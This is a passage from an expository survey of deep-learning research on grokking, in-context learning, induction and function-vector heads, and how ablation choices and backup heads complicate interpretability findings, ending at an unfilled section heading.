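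The better evidence comes from predictions about real transformers. Memorization becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while a general rule does not, so memorization should be more efficient below some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues took networks that had already grokked and continued training them on part of their data. When the part was small enough, test accuracy fell from perfect to nearly zero, which they called *ungrokking*. They also trained 200 new networks on datasets slightly above the estimated critical size, and at least six showed a delayed rise to a middling test accuracy. The theory predicted both behaviours before anyone had reported them.

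Varma and colleagues explain grokking by arguing that weight decay favors efficient circuits, but the best-known example of grokking occurred without weight decay. Power and colleagues switched it off for their division run to emphasize how late generalization can begin. Varma and colleagues accept that grokking without weight decay makes their explanation incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may also favor efficient circuits, though more weakly.

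### Weight norm and lazy training

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, focused on the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. Training loss plotted against the norm typically looks like an L, and test loss like a U, so a network with large weights can fit its training data while generalizing badly. If it starts with large weights, it generalizes well only after weight decay brings the norm down. They induced grokking on image, language and molecule tasks, and eliminated it on arithmetic. On MNIST, they induced it by starting with larger weights.

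Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, accept that large initial weights cause a delay but explain it differently. In *lazy* training, the parameters θ stay so close to their starting values θ₀ that the network behaves like a linear model:

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ∇f(θ₀, x) · (θ − θ₀)

This linear model's features are fixed as the gradients at the start of training. It may fit the training data with features poorly suited to the task. If the parameters later move far enough to change the features, a stage called *rich* training or feature learning, test error falls.

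Multiplying a network's output by a large constant α makes training lazier, as large initial weights do, because tiny changes to the parameters then have large effects on the output. This let Kumar and colleagues change laziness without changing the initial norm. They divided the learning rate by α² to keep the speed of early training comparable. A large α lengthened the delay and a small one removed it, both on MNIST and in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) lists other changes with the same effect, such as larger targets or smaller inputs.

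Kumar and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It grokked while its weight norm rose, so grokking does not always require weight decay or a falling norm. They think weight decay may still speed up the escape from lazy training. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) similarly analyses training as a fast approach to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift towards a better one.

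Grokking does not require feature learning either. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports delayed generalization in linear regression, where the features are fixed. It also shows that adding input dimensions with spurious information can induce grokking on arithmetic tasks.

### A rounding failure in the softmax

Nanda and colleagues' transformer never generalized without weight decay, but Kumar and colleagues' two-layer network did. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced the difference to the loss function and how computers store numbers.

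Cross-entropy depends on the probability that the softmax gives to the right answer. If g_c is the gap between the right answer's logit and the logit of wrong answer c, that probability is

p = 1 / (1 + Σ_c e^(−g_c))

Most training uses 32-bit numbers, which keep 24 binary digits. Adding anything smaller than 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, to 1 therefore gives exactly 1. The term e^(−g) drops below that size when g exceeds 24 × ln 2 ≈ 16.6. At a gap of 16 the term is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and still registers, but at 17 it is 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ and vanishes. (With many wrong answers, the gap can be a little larger if the computer adds up the small terms before adding the 1.)

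Once all the small terms have vanished, p is exactly 1 and the loss is exactly 0. The gradient for the right answer's logit is p − 1, so it is also 0. Prieto and colleagues call this *softmax collapse*. Losing even a tiny gradient matters because Adam divides each step by the gradient's recent size, so a very small gradient can still produce useful steps, but a gradient of zero can't.

The gaps become so large because the network can easily reduce its loss by increasing its logits. Once it fits every training example, multiplying all the logits by a constant greater than 1 makes it more confident without changing any answer. In many networks, scaling up the existing weights does this. Prieto and colleagues found that updates made after the network fit the training data lined up closely with the existing weights, particularly in the last layers.

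They tested the explanation in several ways, all without weight decay:

- Computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers, which raises the critical gap to about 37, postponed collapse and let test accuracy rise further. With 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 113, however, the network still failed to generalize.
- Replacing the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly produced full grokking on that same dataset, while the weight norm rose substantially. They called this version StableMax.
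- Setting the gradients for the right answers to zero by hand, at epoch 6,000 of a run that would otherwise have generalized, stopped further progress.
- Removing the part of each update that points along the existing weights eliminated the delay. In one experiment, test accuracy reached 100% within 400 steps.

Together, the first three tests are strong evidence that the collapse stops the network from generalizing, because the researchers both prevented the collapse and imposed it. The last test suggests that generalization is late because inflating the logits uses up updates that could otherwise improve the solution.

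Weight decay and a stable softmax are therefore alternatives. With little data, a network using an ordinary 32-bit softmax needs weight decay to grok, but one using StableMax does not. The network of Kumar and colleagues did not need weight decay because it trained on squared error, which penalizes outputs that overshoot their targets and so keeps them from growing without limit. When Prieto and colleagues used cross-entropy or deeper networks without regularization, changing α affected how soon the network fitted its training data but never triggered grokking. The division run of Power and colleagues is also less anomalous, because it used half of the table, and Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more data could start to generalize before collapse stopped them.

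### Holding the weight norm fixed

Networks can grok while their weight norm rises, so grokking doesn't require the norm to fall. The norm may still affect the delay before generalization. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (July 2025) still described that causal relationship as unclear. Observation can't settle the question, because weight decay changes much more than the norm.

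Truong, Doan and colleagues controlled the weight norm directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (June 2026). They first trained a small network without normalization layers on addition modulo 59, without constraining its norm. It grokked when its norm reached about 54.6, a value that varied by 1–2% across training sets of different sizes. They then repeated the run with the same starting weights and data, but after memorization they rescaled all the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of 54.6. The table shows the median number of steps to grokking over 16 seeds.

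| Norm held at | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 × free value | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 × free value | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 × free value | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 × free value | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The network grokked at every norm tested, so 54.6 is not a threshold it has to cross. But the delay grew roughly in proportion to e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the norm divided by its free value, so raising ρ by 0.1 roughly doubled the delay. At the lower learning rate, none of the networks held at ρ = 1.30 grokked within 20,000 steps, but most had by 30,000. Stopping at 20,000 steps would have made it look as though a high norm prevents grokking.

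In one control, rescaling the norm to its free value at every step caused little delay, so the rescaling procedure itself was not responsible for the delay. In another, rescaling only once had little effect because the norm drifted back.

Another explanation, which Truong and colleagues attribute to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, is that the delay depends on the size of each update relative to the norm. This can't explain most of the effect. Raising the norm from 0.85 to 1.30 makes updates only about a third smaller relative to the norm, but the delay grew 19-fold at the lower learning rate. In the table, an eightfold change in the learning rate altered the delay by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2.

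The norm's control over timing has clear limits:

- Holding the norm *below* its free value sped up grokking no more than stronger weight decay did, so only the slowdown above it counts as a separate effect.
- At 1.30, the delay was about 30% shorter than the exponential formula predicts. In the smallest task, addition modulo 31, networks held at 0.85 did not grok within the allotted steps.
- In a transformer with LayerNorm, holding the norm of any one group of weights had only a weak and unspecific effect. LayerNorm rescales the activity inside the network to a standard size, so the size of the weights before it has little influence on the output. Without LayerNorm, the exponential delay returned and was about twice as steep.
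- On sparse parity, where the label depends on whether an odd number of a few relevant bits are switched on, a high norm did no more than weak weight decay did.

The norm controls the delay when it also sets the scale of the network's output. This fits the findings on α, which changes the output scale directly. It may also help explain the exponential, since larger weights can produce larger logit gaps, and the cross-entropy gradient shrinks exponentially as those gaps grow. But Truong and colleagues do not derive the exponent, so this explanation remains a guess.

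### A provable delay without weight decay

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, published in October 2026, reduced grokking to a model simple enough for proofs. Each example has one informative feature, equal to its label (+1 or −1) multiplied by a small number ε, and d noise features that have nothing to do with the label. The model's output is

f = u · v · (informative feature) + w · (noise features)

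where u, v and the list w are the parameters, and training minimizes squared error. With n examples, where n is slightly larger than d, the model can quickly fit most training labels using chance patterns in the noise. The contribution of the informative feature, θ = εuv, has to grow from a small starting value. Once the noise weights have settled, and with no weight decay, it follows

dθ/dt ≈ 2ε(1 − d/n) · θ(1 − θ)

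θ grows slowly because ε is small, the noise features already fit most of the labels, and θ's growth rate is proportional to its size. For 400 examples, 360 noise features, ε = 0.01 and a starting θ of 0.01, the formulas predict that test accuracy reaches 95% after about 3,100 units of time. The time the noise weights take to do most of their fitting does not depend on ε. In experiments with the same ε and numbers of examples and features, and with no weight decay, test accuracy always eventually reached 100%.

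Adding weight decay to this model lengthens the delay, and too much of it keeps test accuracy from ever reaching the target. Nanda and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made grokking faster in their transformer, so the direction of the effect depends on the set-up. When d is very close to n, the noise features also have weak directions like those behind the double descent peak. These directions add a further delay, during which leftover noise weights still spoil the model's predictions even though it has almost fully learned the informative feature.

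The proof settles whether grokking can occur without weight decay, but only for a model that is given its useful feature. The transformer has to learn its waves, which may be slow for other reasons.

### Onset, timing and the final solution

Grokking is a delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, so an intervention can remove it by changing when either one happens. Networks usually receive each number modulo 113 as a list of 113 entries, with a single 1 marking the number. In another experiment, Prieto and colleagues used random binary codes of length 14 instead, and training and test accuracy rose together without regularization. The delay disappeared at least in part because the codes made the data harder to memorize.

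Many changes can switch grokking on or off without contradicting one another, because some affect whether the network ever generalizes (*onset*) and others affect when it does (*timing*). Softmax collapse can prevent onset by halting learning altogether, and weight decay can prevent the collapse. The output scale and the weight norm affect timing, and can change the delay by a large factor in networks that would generalize anyway. The two effects are easy to confuse because every experiment has a limited number of steps, so a long delay looks like a failure to generalize.

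A third question is which solution the network ends up with. In the ungrokking experiments, Varma and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay and found that the curves of final test accuracy against dataset size almost perfectly overlapped. As long as there was some weight decay, the outcome depended on the amount of data rather than the strength of the decay. The wave-based solution does not seem to require any weight decay. Prieto and colleagues found that a network trained with StableMax and no weight decay also concentrated on a few frequencies, although they call this evidence superficial. The type of regularization can still affect the details. With dropout, the networks of Nanda and colleagues learned a version of the same algorithm but spread the representation of their input numbers over many frequencies instead of a few.

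Accuracy curves alone can't separate these questions, but measurements inside the network can help. When Nanda and colleagues removed weight decay, a flat test curve could have meant that the circuit had formed but memorized answers were masking it. The excluded loss, one such measurement, never rose in that run, which suggests that the circuit had not formed.

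## In-context learning traced to data and attention heads

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from the prompt alone, whereas double descent and grokking concern how well a network handles new examples of its training task. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a language model can continue with "Cairo" without any change to its parameters or an instruction to name capitals. Researchers could already produce this ability deliberately by training networks on sequences in which the meaning of the labels keeps changing. Language models are trained only to predict the next token, not explicitly to learn from examples, yet the ability appeared in OpenAI's GPT-2 and drew wide attention with GPT-3 in 2020. Researchers have since looked for its cause in the statistics of the training data and in specific attention heads.

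### Which properties of the data matter

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, suspected that the unusual statistics of natural text encourage in-context learning. Words come in bursts, so a rare surname may appear ten times in one article and nowhere else. A few words are very common and most are rare. Many words change meaning with their context. A typical image dataset has none of these properties, because its classes appear equally often, in random order, each with one fixed label.

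To vary the properties separately, they used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. In each training sequence, a 12-layer transformer received eight images, each followed by its label, and had to predict the label of a final image. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could succeed by memorizing labels. In a *bursty* sequence, the final character also appeared three times among the first eight images, so the network could instead find a matching image and use the label next to it. A second character also appeared three times, which stopped the network from relying on the most common label.

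Two tests distinguish these strategies. The in-context test uses two characters that the network has never seen, randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1, with four examples of each. Guessing between the two labels scores 50%. The test of *in-weights learning*, or memorization in the parameters, uses familiar characters with their usual labels but leaves the final character out of the examples. Guessing on this test usually scores about 1 in 1,600.

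| Change to the training recipe | In-context learning | In-weights learning |
|---|---|---|
| More bursty sequences | Rises | Falls |
| More characters, from 100 to 1,600 | Rises | Falls |
| More variation between images of a character | Tends to rise | Falls |
| More unequal character frequencies | Falls | Rises for common characters, up to a point |
| Recurrent network instead of a transformer | Never above chance | Worse |

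In-context learning needed both bursts and a large number of characters. It also became stronger when each character had several possible labels, with one chosen at random for each sequence. This makes sense because the network can label a bursty sequence correctly either by memorizing labels or by using the examples in the sequence, so changes that make memorization harder push it towards using the examples.

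Chan and colleagues point out a confound in one of their ablations. They raised the number of characters to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, and in-context learning improved further. But some characters look the same after a rotation or a flip, so the same image appeared under several labels, which on its own strengthens in-context learning.

In most of these experiments, a network learned one strategy and did poorly at the other, whereas language models can do both. Chan and colleagues got a network to do both by making some characters more common than others. They used a Zipfian distribution, in which the frequency of the x-th most common character is proportional to 1/x^α. With α = 0, all characters were equally common and the network learned only from context. With α = 1, it still learned well from context and also memorized the ten most common characters, which make up about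 29% of the data, but never the rare ones. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an α of about 1, though Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may differ in other training set-ups.

Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size. Chan and colleagues matched them to the transformer in depth, width and number of parameters, and searched over training settings, but none of the recurrent networks learned from context. The recurrent networks were also worse at memorizing, so a stronger preference for memorization can't explain the failure. But swapping the whole architecture changes many things at once, so the experiment does not identify which part of a transformer is responsible for in-context learning.

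In-context learning could also fade as training continued. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) reproduced this by rerunning the task with every sequence bursty. In-context accuracy rose early, then declined as memorization improved. When they reassigned the labels in every sequence so that memorizing them was useless, all four types of network they tried approached 100% accuracy by the end of a million steps. Competition from memorization is therefore a likely cause of the decline.

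### How an induction head works

In the Omniglot task, a network can find an earlier image that matches the current one and copy what came next. *Induction heads* do this with text. Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and later A appears again. Two attention heads in different layers then work together:

1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* copies information about each token into the position after it. B's position now also contains the information that A came just before.
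2. In a later layer, the induction head compares a list of numbers from the current position, called the query, with one from each earlier position, called the key. At the second A, the query matches keys that carry the information "A came just before". B's position therefore gets most of the attention weight.
3. The induction head copies B's identity into its output, which raises the logit for B as the next token.

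This works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared together in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore defined induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token, which they called *prefix matching*, and raises that token's logit. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't have induction heads, because the second step uses the output of the first.

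If this account is right, disabling the previous-token heads should stop the copying. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested this in three models with a billion or more parameters. In Pythia 1B, removing eight of these heads cut accuracy on a synthetic copying test from 4.05% to zero, while removing randomly chosen heads left it at 4.40%. The result fits the account, but the intact model already failed on almost every example. In another model, OLMoE, removing random heads also eliminated most of the accuracy.

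### Causal evidence in small models, correlations in large ones

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, rather than by accuracy on a task. A model that uses its context well should predict later tokens better. The loss is again cross-entropy, measured here in nats, which are units based on the natural logarithm.

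"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, the loss at token 500 of the context was at first less than 0.15 nats lower than at token 50. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this gap rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats, where it stayed. With a gap of 0.4 nats, the probability given to the right token is typically about 1.5 times higher at token 500. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. The one-layer model showed none of these changes.

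The changes in individual predictions also looked like copying. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models got better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

Timing alone can't show that induction heads cause the improvement. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model may learn in this window to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once. They therefore changed the architecture so that even a single layer could form induction heads. Their "smeared" keys mix each position's key with the one before it:

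new key_j = s · key_j + (1 − s) · key_(j−1)

The model learns a value of s between 0 and 1 for each head. The change gives the induction head the information it would otherwise need from a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. So making induction heads easier to form is enough to make the improvement appear earlier, at least in small models.

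The strongest evidence came from component ablations. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning, as measured by the loss difference. Most transformers also contain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention layers. MLPs complicate the interpretation because they can process what the heads pass on. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models. They rated their evidence as follows.

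| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

As evidence that the hypothesis extends to large models, they found induction heads that did more than copy exact words. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model helped with a made-up classification task, in which lines such as "purple frog: 2" followed the rule that a colour and an animal give 2. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the right category, even when the words differed. Such heads make the general hypothesis plausible, but a few examples don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on these heads.

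*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the single strongest induction head from small public models and measured the effect on a copying test. The effect was clearly larger than for random heads in three models, but weak or statistically insignificant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did as much damage or more. In the smallest Pythia model, the score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. The weak results are hard to interpret because other induction heads may do the same job as the one removed.

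### Clamping parts of the network during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, examined that redundancy in a two-layer, attention-only transformer. Each training sequence had two labelled Omniglot characters and a third image that matched one of them. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so memorizing them could not help. The network learned from only 50 characters, which shows that training does not need as many characters as Chan and colleagues used when labels are never fixed.

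The network first learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, the loss suddenly dropped, accuracy reached 99.99%, and several induction heads formed. Removing the strongest, Head 3, from the finished network left accuracy at around 98%, as did removing all the other second-layer heads instead. Ablating one head at a time would therefore make each one seem unimportant. When Singh and colleagues trained new networks with only one active head in the second layer, each head could learn the task alone, though more slowly.

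These tests still don't explain the plateau or the sudden drop. To study those, Singh and colleagues developed *clamping*, which holds chosen activations at the desired values from the start of training while the rest of the network learns as usual. If the loss then falls early and smoothly, learning the clamped part had been causing the delay. They compare the technique to optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control particular neurons.

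A simple model shows why several parts that learn smoothly can produce a sudden change together. Singh and colleagues used three lists of numbers that must multiply to a target. With a single number for each list and a target of 1, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², and gradient descent changes a at the rate

da/dt = (1 − abc) · bc

If all three numbers start at 0.1, a initially grows at a rate of about 0.01, because b and c are small. Clamping c at 1 raises the rate to about 0.1, and clamping both b and c at 1 raises it to 0.9. With nothing clamped, each number grows slowly while the other two are small, so the loss barely moves until all three have grown and then falls quickly.

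Singh and colleagues then clamped parts of the induction circuit, using a network with only Head 3 active in its second layer.

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention of the previous-token head | Everything else | Much the same |
| Whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
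| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Nearly smoothly |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smoothly |

The sudden drop thus seems to depend on three parts: passing on information about the previous token, matching it with the current one, and copying the label to the output. Varying the data showed that copying can also cause the delay, though earlier work had mostly treated it as the easy part. More characters slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes postponed the drop in the full network, so its loss curve alone could not have shown which part caused the delay.

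Clamping can test what caused the delay in learning, which neither ablations of the finished network nor snapshots from training can do. It works by supplying a part in an ideal form, which an ordinary network never receives. When Singh and colleagues clamped the previous-token step, for example, they also kept its output separate from the other information at the same position, so some of the speed-up may come from that separation. Their results also come from a two-layer network, so they don't establish that the same three parts determine the timing in a large language model.

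### Function-vector heads in larger models

*Function-vector heads* offer a rival explanation of in-context learning. Each carries a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as "give the capital". To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on correct examples and measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer. Adding the combined outputs of such heads to a model can make it perform the task without useful examples.

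Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They defined each type as the top 2% of heads on the corresponding score. In seven models no head belonged to both groups, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were correlated, and a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads. Removing more and more heads with high induction scores will therefore remove function-vector heads too.

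They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt, and disabled heads by replacing their outputs with average values. Removing either induction heads or function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, and function-vector heads had the larger effect. Then they controlled for the correlation between the two types by sparing the top function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. With this control, in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. In the smallest model, the two types had similar effects.

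Yin and Steinhardt also tested the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In most of the larger models, induction heads mattered more for this measure than function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. The two groups had measured different abilities under the name "in-context learning". Predicting later tokens well depends partly on copying names and phrases, which contributes little to tasks such as naming the capital of Egypt.

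Function-vector heads in the finished models may still have developed from earlier induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later declined, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head turn into an induction head. They speculated that induction heads are a precursor to function-vector heads. They could not test this by ablating finished models, so they suggested removing induction heads during training.

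### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran a version of that experiment in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (first titled *In-Context Learning Without Copying*). They first tried to suppress induction heads directly. When they penalized the heads' attention pattern, the model learned to copy by reading the same information from a neighbouring position. When they reset the weights of any head that began to look like an induction head, a small model formed three times as many induction heads as usual.

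The HAPAX training method removes the incentive to copy by leaving a token out of the training loss if the same token has already followed the same predecessor earlier in the text. The model still reads the repeated text but is not trained to predict those tokens. For a 1-billion-parameter model, this excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss. After 5,000 steps, the model continued a repeated random sequence correctly only 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% after ordinary training. A control that excluded the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so training on fewer tokens does not by itself explain the failure to copy.

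Induction heads also no longer formed suddenly. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Two more pairs of runs, with other seeds and on different hardware, showed a similar pattern.

Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 *abstractive* tasks, in which the model has to produce an answer rather than extract it from the question. The table gives average accuracy with five examples in the prompt.

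| Tasks | Ordinary, 1B | HAPAX, 1B | Ordinary, 2.8B | HAPAX, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| All 34, right answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% | 18.4% | 30.3% |
| Synonyms, antonyms, plurals and past tenses | 30.3% | 39.8% | 36.1% | 41.8% |
| Translation of single words | 4.3% | 6.1% | 9.6% | 13.3% |

The second row makes HAPAX look better than it probably is. HAPAX scores the model only on tokens that do not repeat an earlier pair, so it trains the model to predict something new. In a sentiment task, where every answer follows the same marker, this should make the model less likely to choose a label that has already appeared. That hurts on ordinary prompts, where the 1B HAPAX model scored 17.4% on sentiment and the ordinary model scored 64.6%. It helps when the experimenters remove the right answer from the examples, and there the HAPAX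 model scored 36.8% and the ordinary model 2.7%. The last two rows are better evidence, since the examples in those tasks rarely contain the right answer. The HAPAX models did at least as well on them, although accuracy was low for both kinds of model.

Abstractive learning also began at about the same time in both kinds of model, and function-vector heads still formed and mattered. These abilities therefore do not require strong induction heads to appear abruptly. They may still require some weaker form of matching, because HAPAX did not eliminate copying. A stricter version that also excluded near-repetitions, 52.5% of all tokens, suppressed copying further, but average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%. The cause of this fall is unclear because so much of the training signal was missing.

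The results also show that the sudden jump in the phase change mostly reflects the onset of copying. In the ordinary model, the jump disappeared when Şahin and colleagues considered only tokens that copying could not predict. In HAPAX models, the advantage in predicting the 500th token over the 50th shrank during training even as abstractive accuracy improved.

### What remains of the original account

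Olsson and colleagues were right about the copying mechanism and its link to the abrupt improvement in predicting later tokens. Later ablations extend the copying result to larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their predictions of synthetic sequences to chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Removing the induction heads from a 3-billion-parameter model made its predictions much worse, but they stayed above chance.

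The broader hypothesis, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, has not held up for learning a task from examples, though their contribution is not always negligible. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) found that removing prefix-matching heads from SpiritLM, a model of speech and text, reduced in-context learning far more than removing random heads. The paper grouped heads by prefix matching, so some of those it removed may also be function-vector heads, which could account for part of the drop.

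The importance of a type of attention head depends on how the model acquired its layers as well as on its size. Kapl and colleagues compared an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with one that started shallow and grew by duplicating its layers, and with another that applied some of its layers twice. Removing the top induction heads damaged few-shot performance and later-token prediction more in the latter two models than in the ordinary one. In the grown model, duplication had copied early induction heads into many layers.

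Copying can also compete with more general ways of using a prompt. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave models made-up words whose endings depended on two properties, such as size and number. Each prompt defined the endings and showed three of the four combinations, and the model had to supply the fourth. It could combine the definitions, which gave the correct answer, or copy an ending from the most similar example. Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight the correct one, and three fell in between.

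After 336 to 630 billion tokens of training, the requested property began to influence OLMo-2-7B's answer more than the similar example did. Accuracy passed chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, roughly 300 times the token count at which Olsson and colleagues saw the phase change in their models. An ability that appears this late is hard to attribute to the first appearance of induction heads.

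Yang and colleagues also tested whether copying was preventing the model from giving the correct answer. They continued training a small model with a penalty that reduced ten copy-favouring heads' attention to the misleading ending nearly to zero. The model still never generated the correct form. A somewhat larger model from the same family did generate it after training on synthetic documents that defined endings and then prompted for them.

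## What goes wrong when parts of a trained network are removed

Much of the evidence about induction heads and function-vector heads comes from disabling them in trained models. Later layers still take a list of numbers from a disabled head as input, so the researcher has to choose those numbers. A poor choice can exaggerate the head's importance, while self-repair, in which other parts of the network compensate for the disabled head, can hide nearly all of an important head's contribution.

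### What to put in place of the missing part

Suppose a researcher sets the output of one component to a value r. The component's measured importance is the resulting increase in the average loss:

Δ(r) = E[L(M_r(x))] − E[L(M(x))]

Here M is the intact model, M_r is the model with the replacement, and E averages over inputs x. The simplest r is zero. Researchers also use the component's mean output, its output on another input picked at random (resampling), or its output on a matched prompt that differs only in the information of interest. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposed using the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest loss, found by gradient descent. This loss measures how far the ablated model's predictions differ from the intact model's.

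A made-up component shows how much the choice matters. It outputs 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the rest. The model gives that number as its answer, and the loss is the squared distance from the intact model's answer. The last column of the table shows what Li and Janson measured for the median component in GPT-2 small.

| Replacement | Δ in the example | Δ for the best constant, as a share of Δ for this replacement |
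|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 11.1% |
| Output on a random input | 2 | 17.7% |
| Mean output | 1 | 33.0% |
| Output on a matched prompt | Depends on the prompt | 88.9% |
| Best constant | 1 | 100% |

In the example, knowing whether the component output 9 or 11 is worth 1. Setting the output to zero also removes the 10 or so that is present on every input, which causes nearly all of the measured damage. Li and Janson call the loss of information *deletion* and the harm from a misleading replacement *spoofing*. The replacement may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with signals from other components and produce internal activity that never occurred in training. Zero, the mean, a random input's value and the best constant all ignore the current input, so each deletes all the information the component carried about it. Any damage beyond that of the best constant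 must therefore be spoofing, which makes up almost nine-tenths of the zero-ablation effect for the median component.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a real case that resembles the example. Qwen3-0.6B chose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the logit advantage of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also carried over to new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons matter for knowing capitals, but the answer barely changed when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions. Typically, their activation was about 2.5 and varied by only 0.12 between questions, so zeroing them had removed a nearly constant signal that the model relies on regardless of the question.

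Resampling would have caught this error, and Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, prefer it to any constant. Researchers usually want to know whether the present model uses information from a component for a task. A constant removes variation that later layers normally receive, so it tests a slightly different model. But resampling can spoof too, since a head that should pass on "Mary" will now pass on some other name and push the model towards it. The best constant gives a better estimate of how well the other components could do without the information, although the component may never produce that value on a real input.

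### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known failure of ablation comes from a study of how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model prefers "Mary" to "John", and it picks the right name in 99.3% of such sentences. On average the right name's logit is 3.56 higher than the other's. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked backwards from the output and identified a *circuit* of 26 attention heads that does most of the work:

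1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Previous-token heads and induction heads supply the same signal by another route.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use the signal to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output.

Two "negative" name movers do the opposite of the third step, lowering the score of the right name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these name movers keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

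To disable a head, they replaced its output with its mean over sentences that had the same grammar but used three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. A mean over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which the circuit uses.

Wang and colleagues then disabled all three name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to write the correct name to the output, and the researchers called the eight strongest *backup name movers*. Before the ablation, four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers, while the other four had behaved in various ways, such as copying both names equally. This ablation alone would have made the name movers seem almost irrelevant.

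Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout during training, which could teach the network to cope with missing parts.

### How much the network repairs itself

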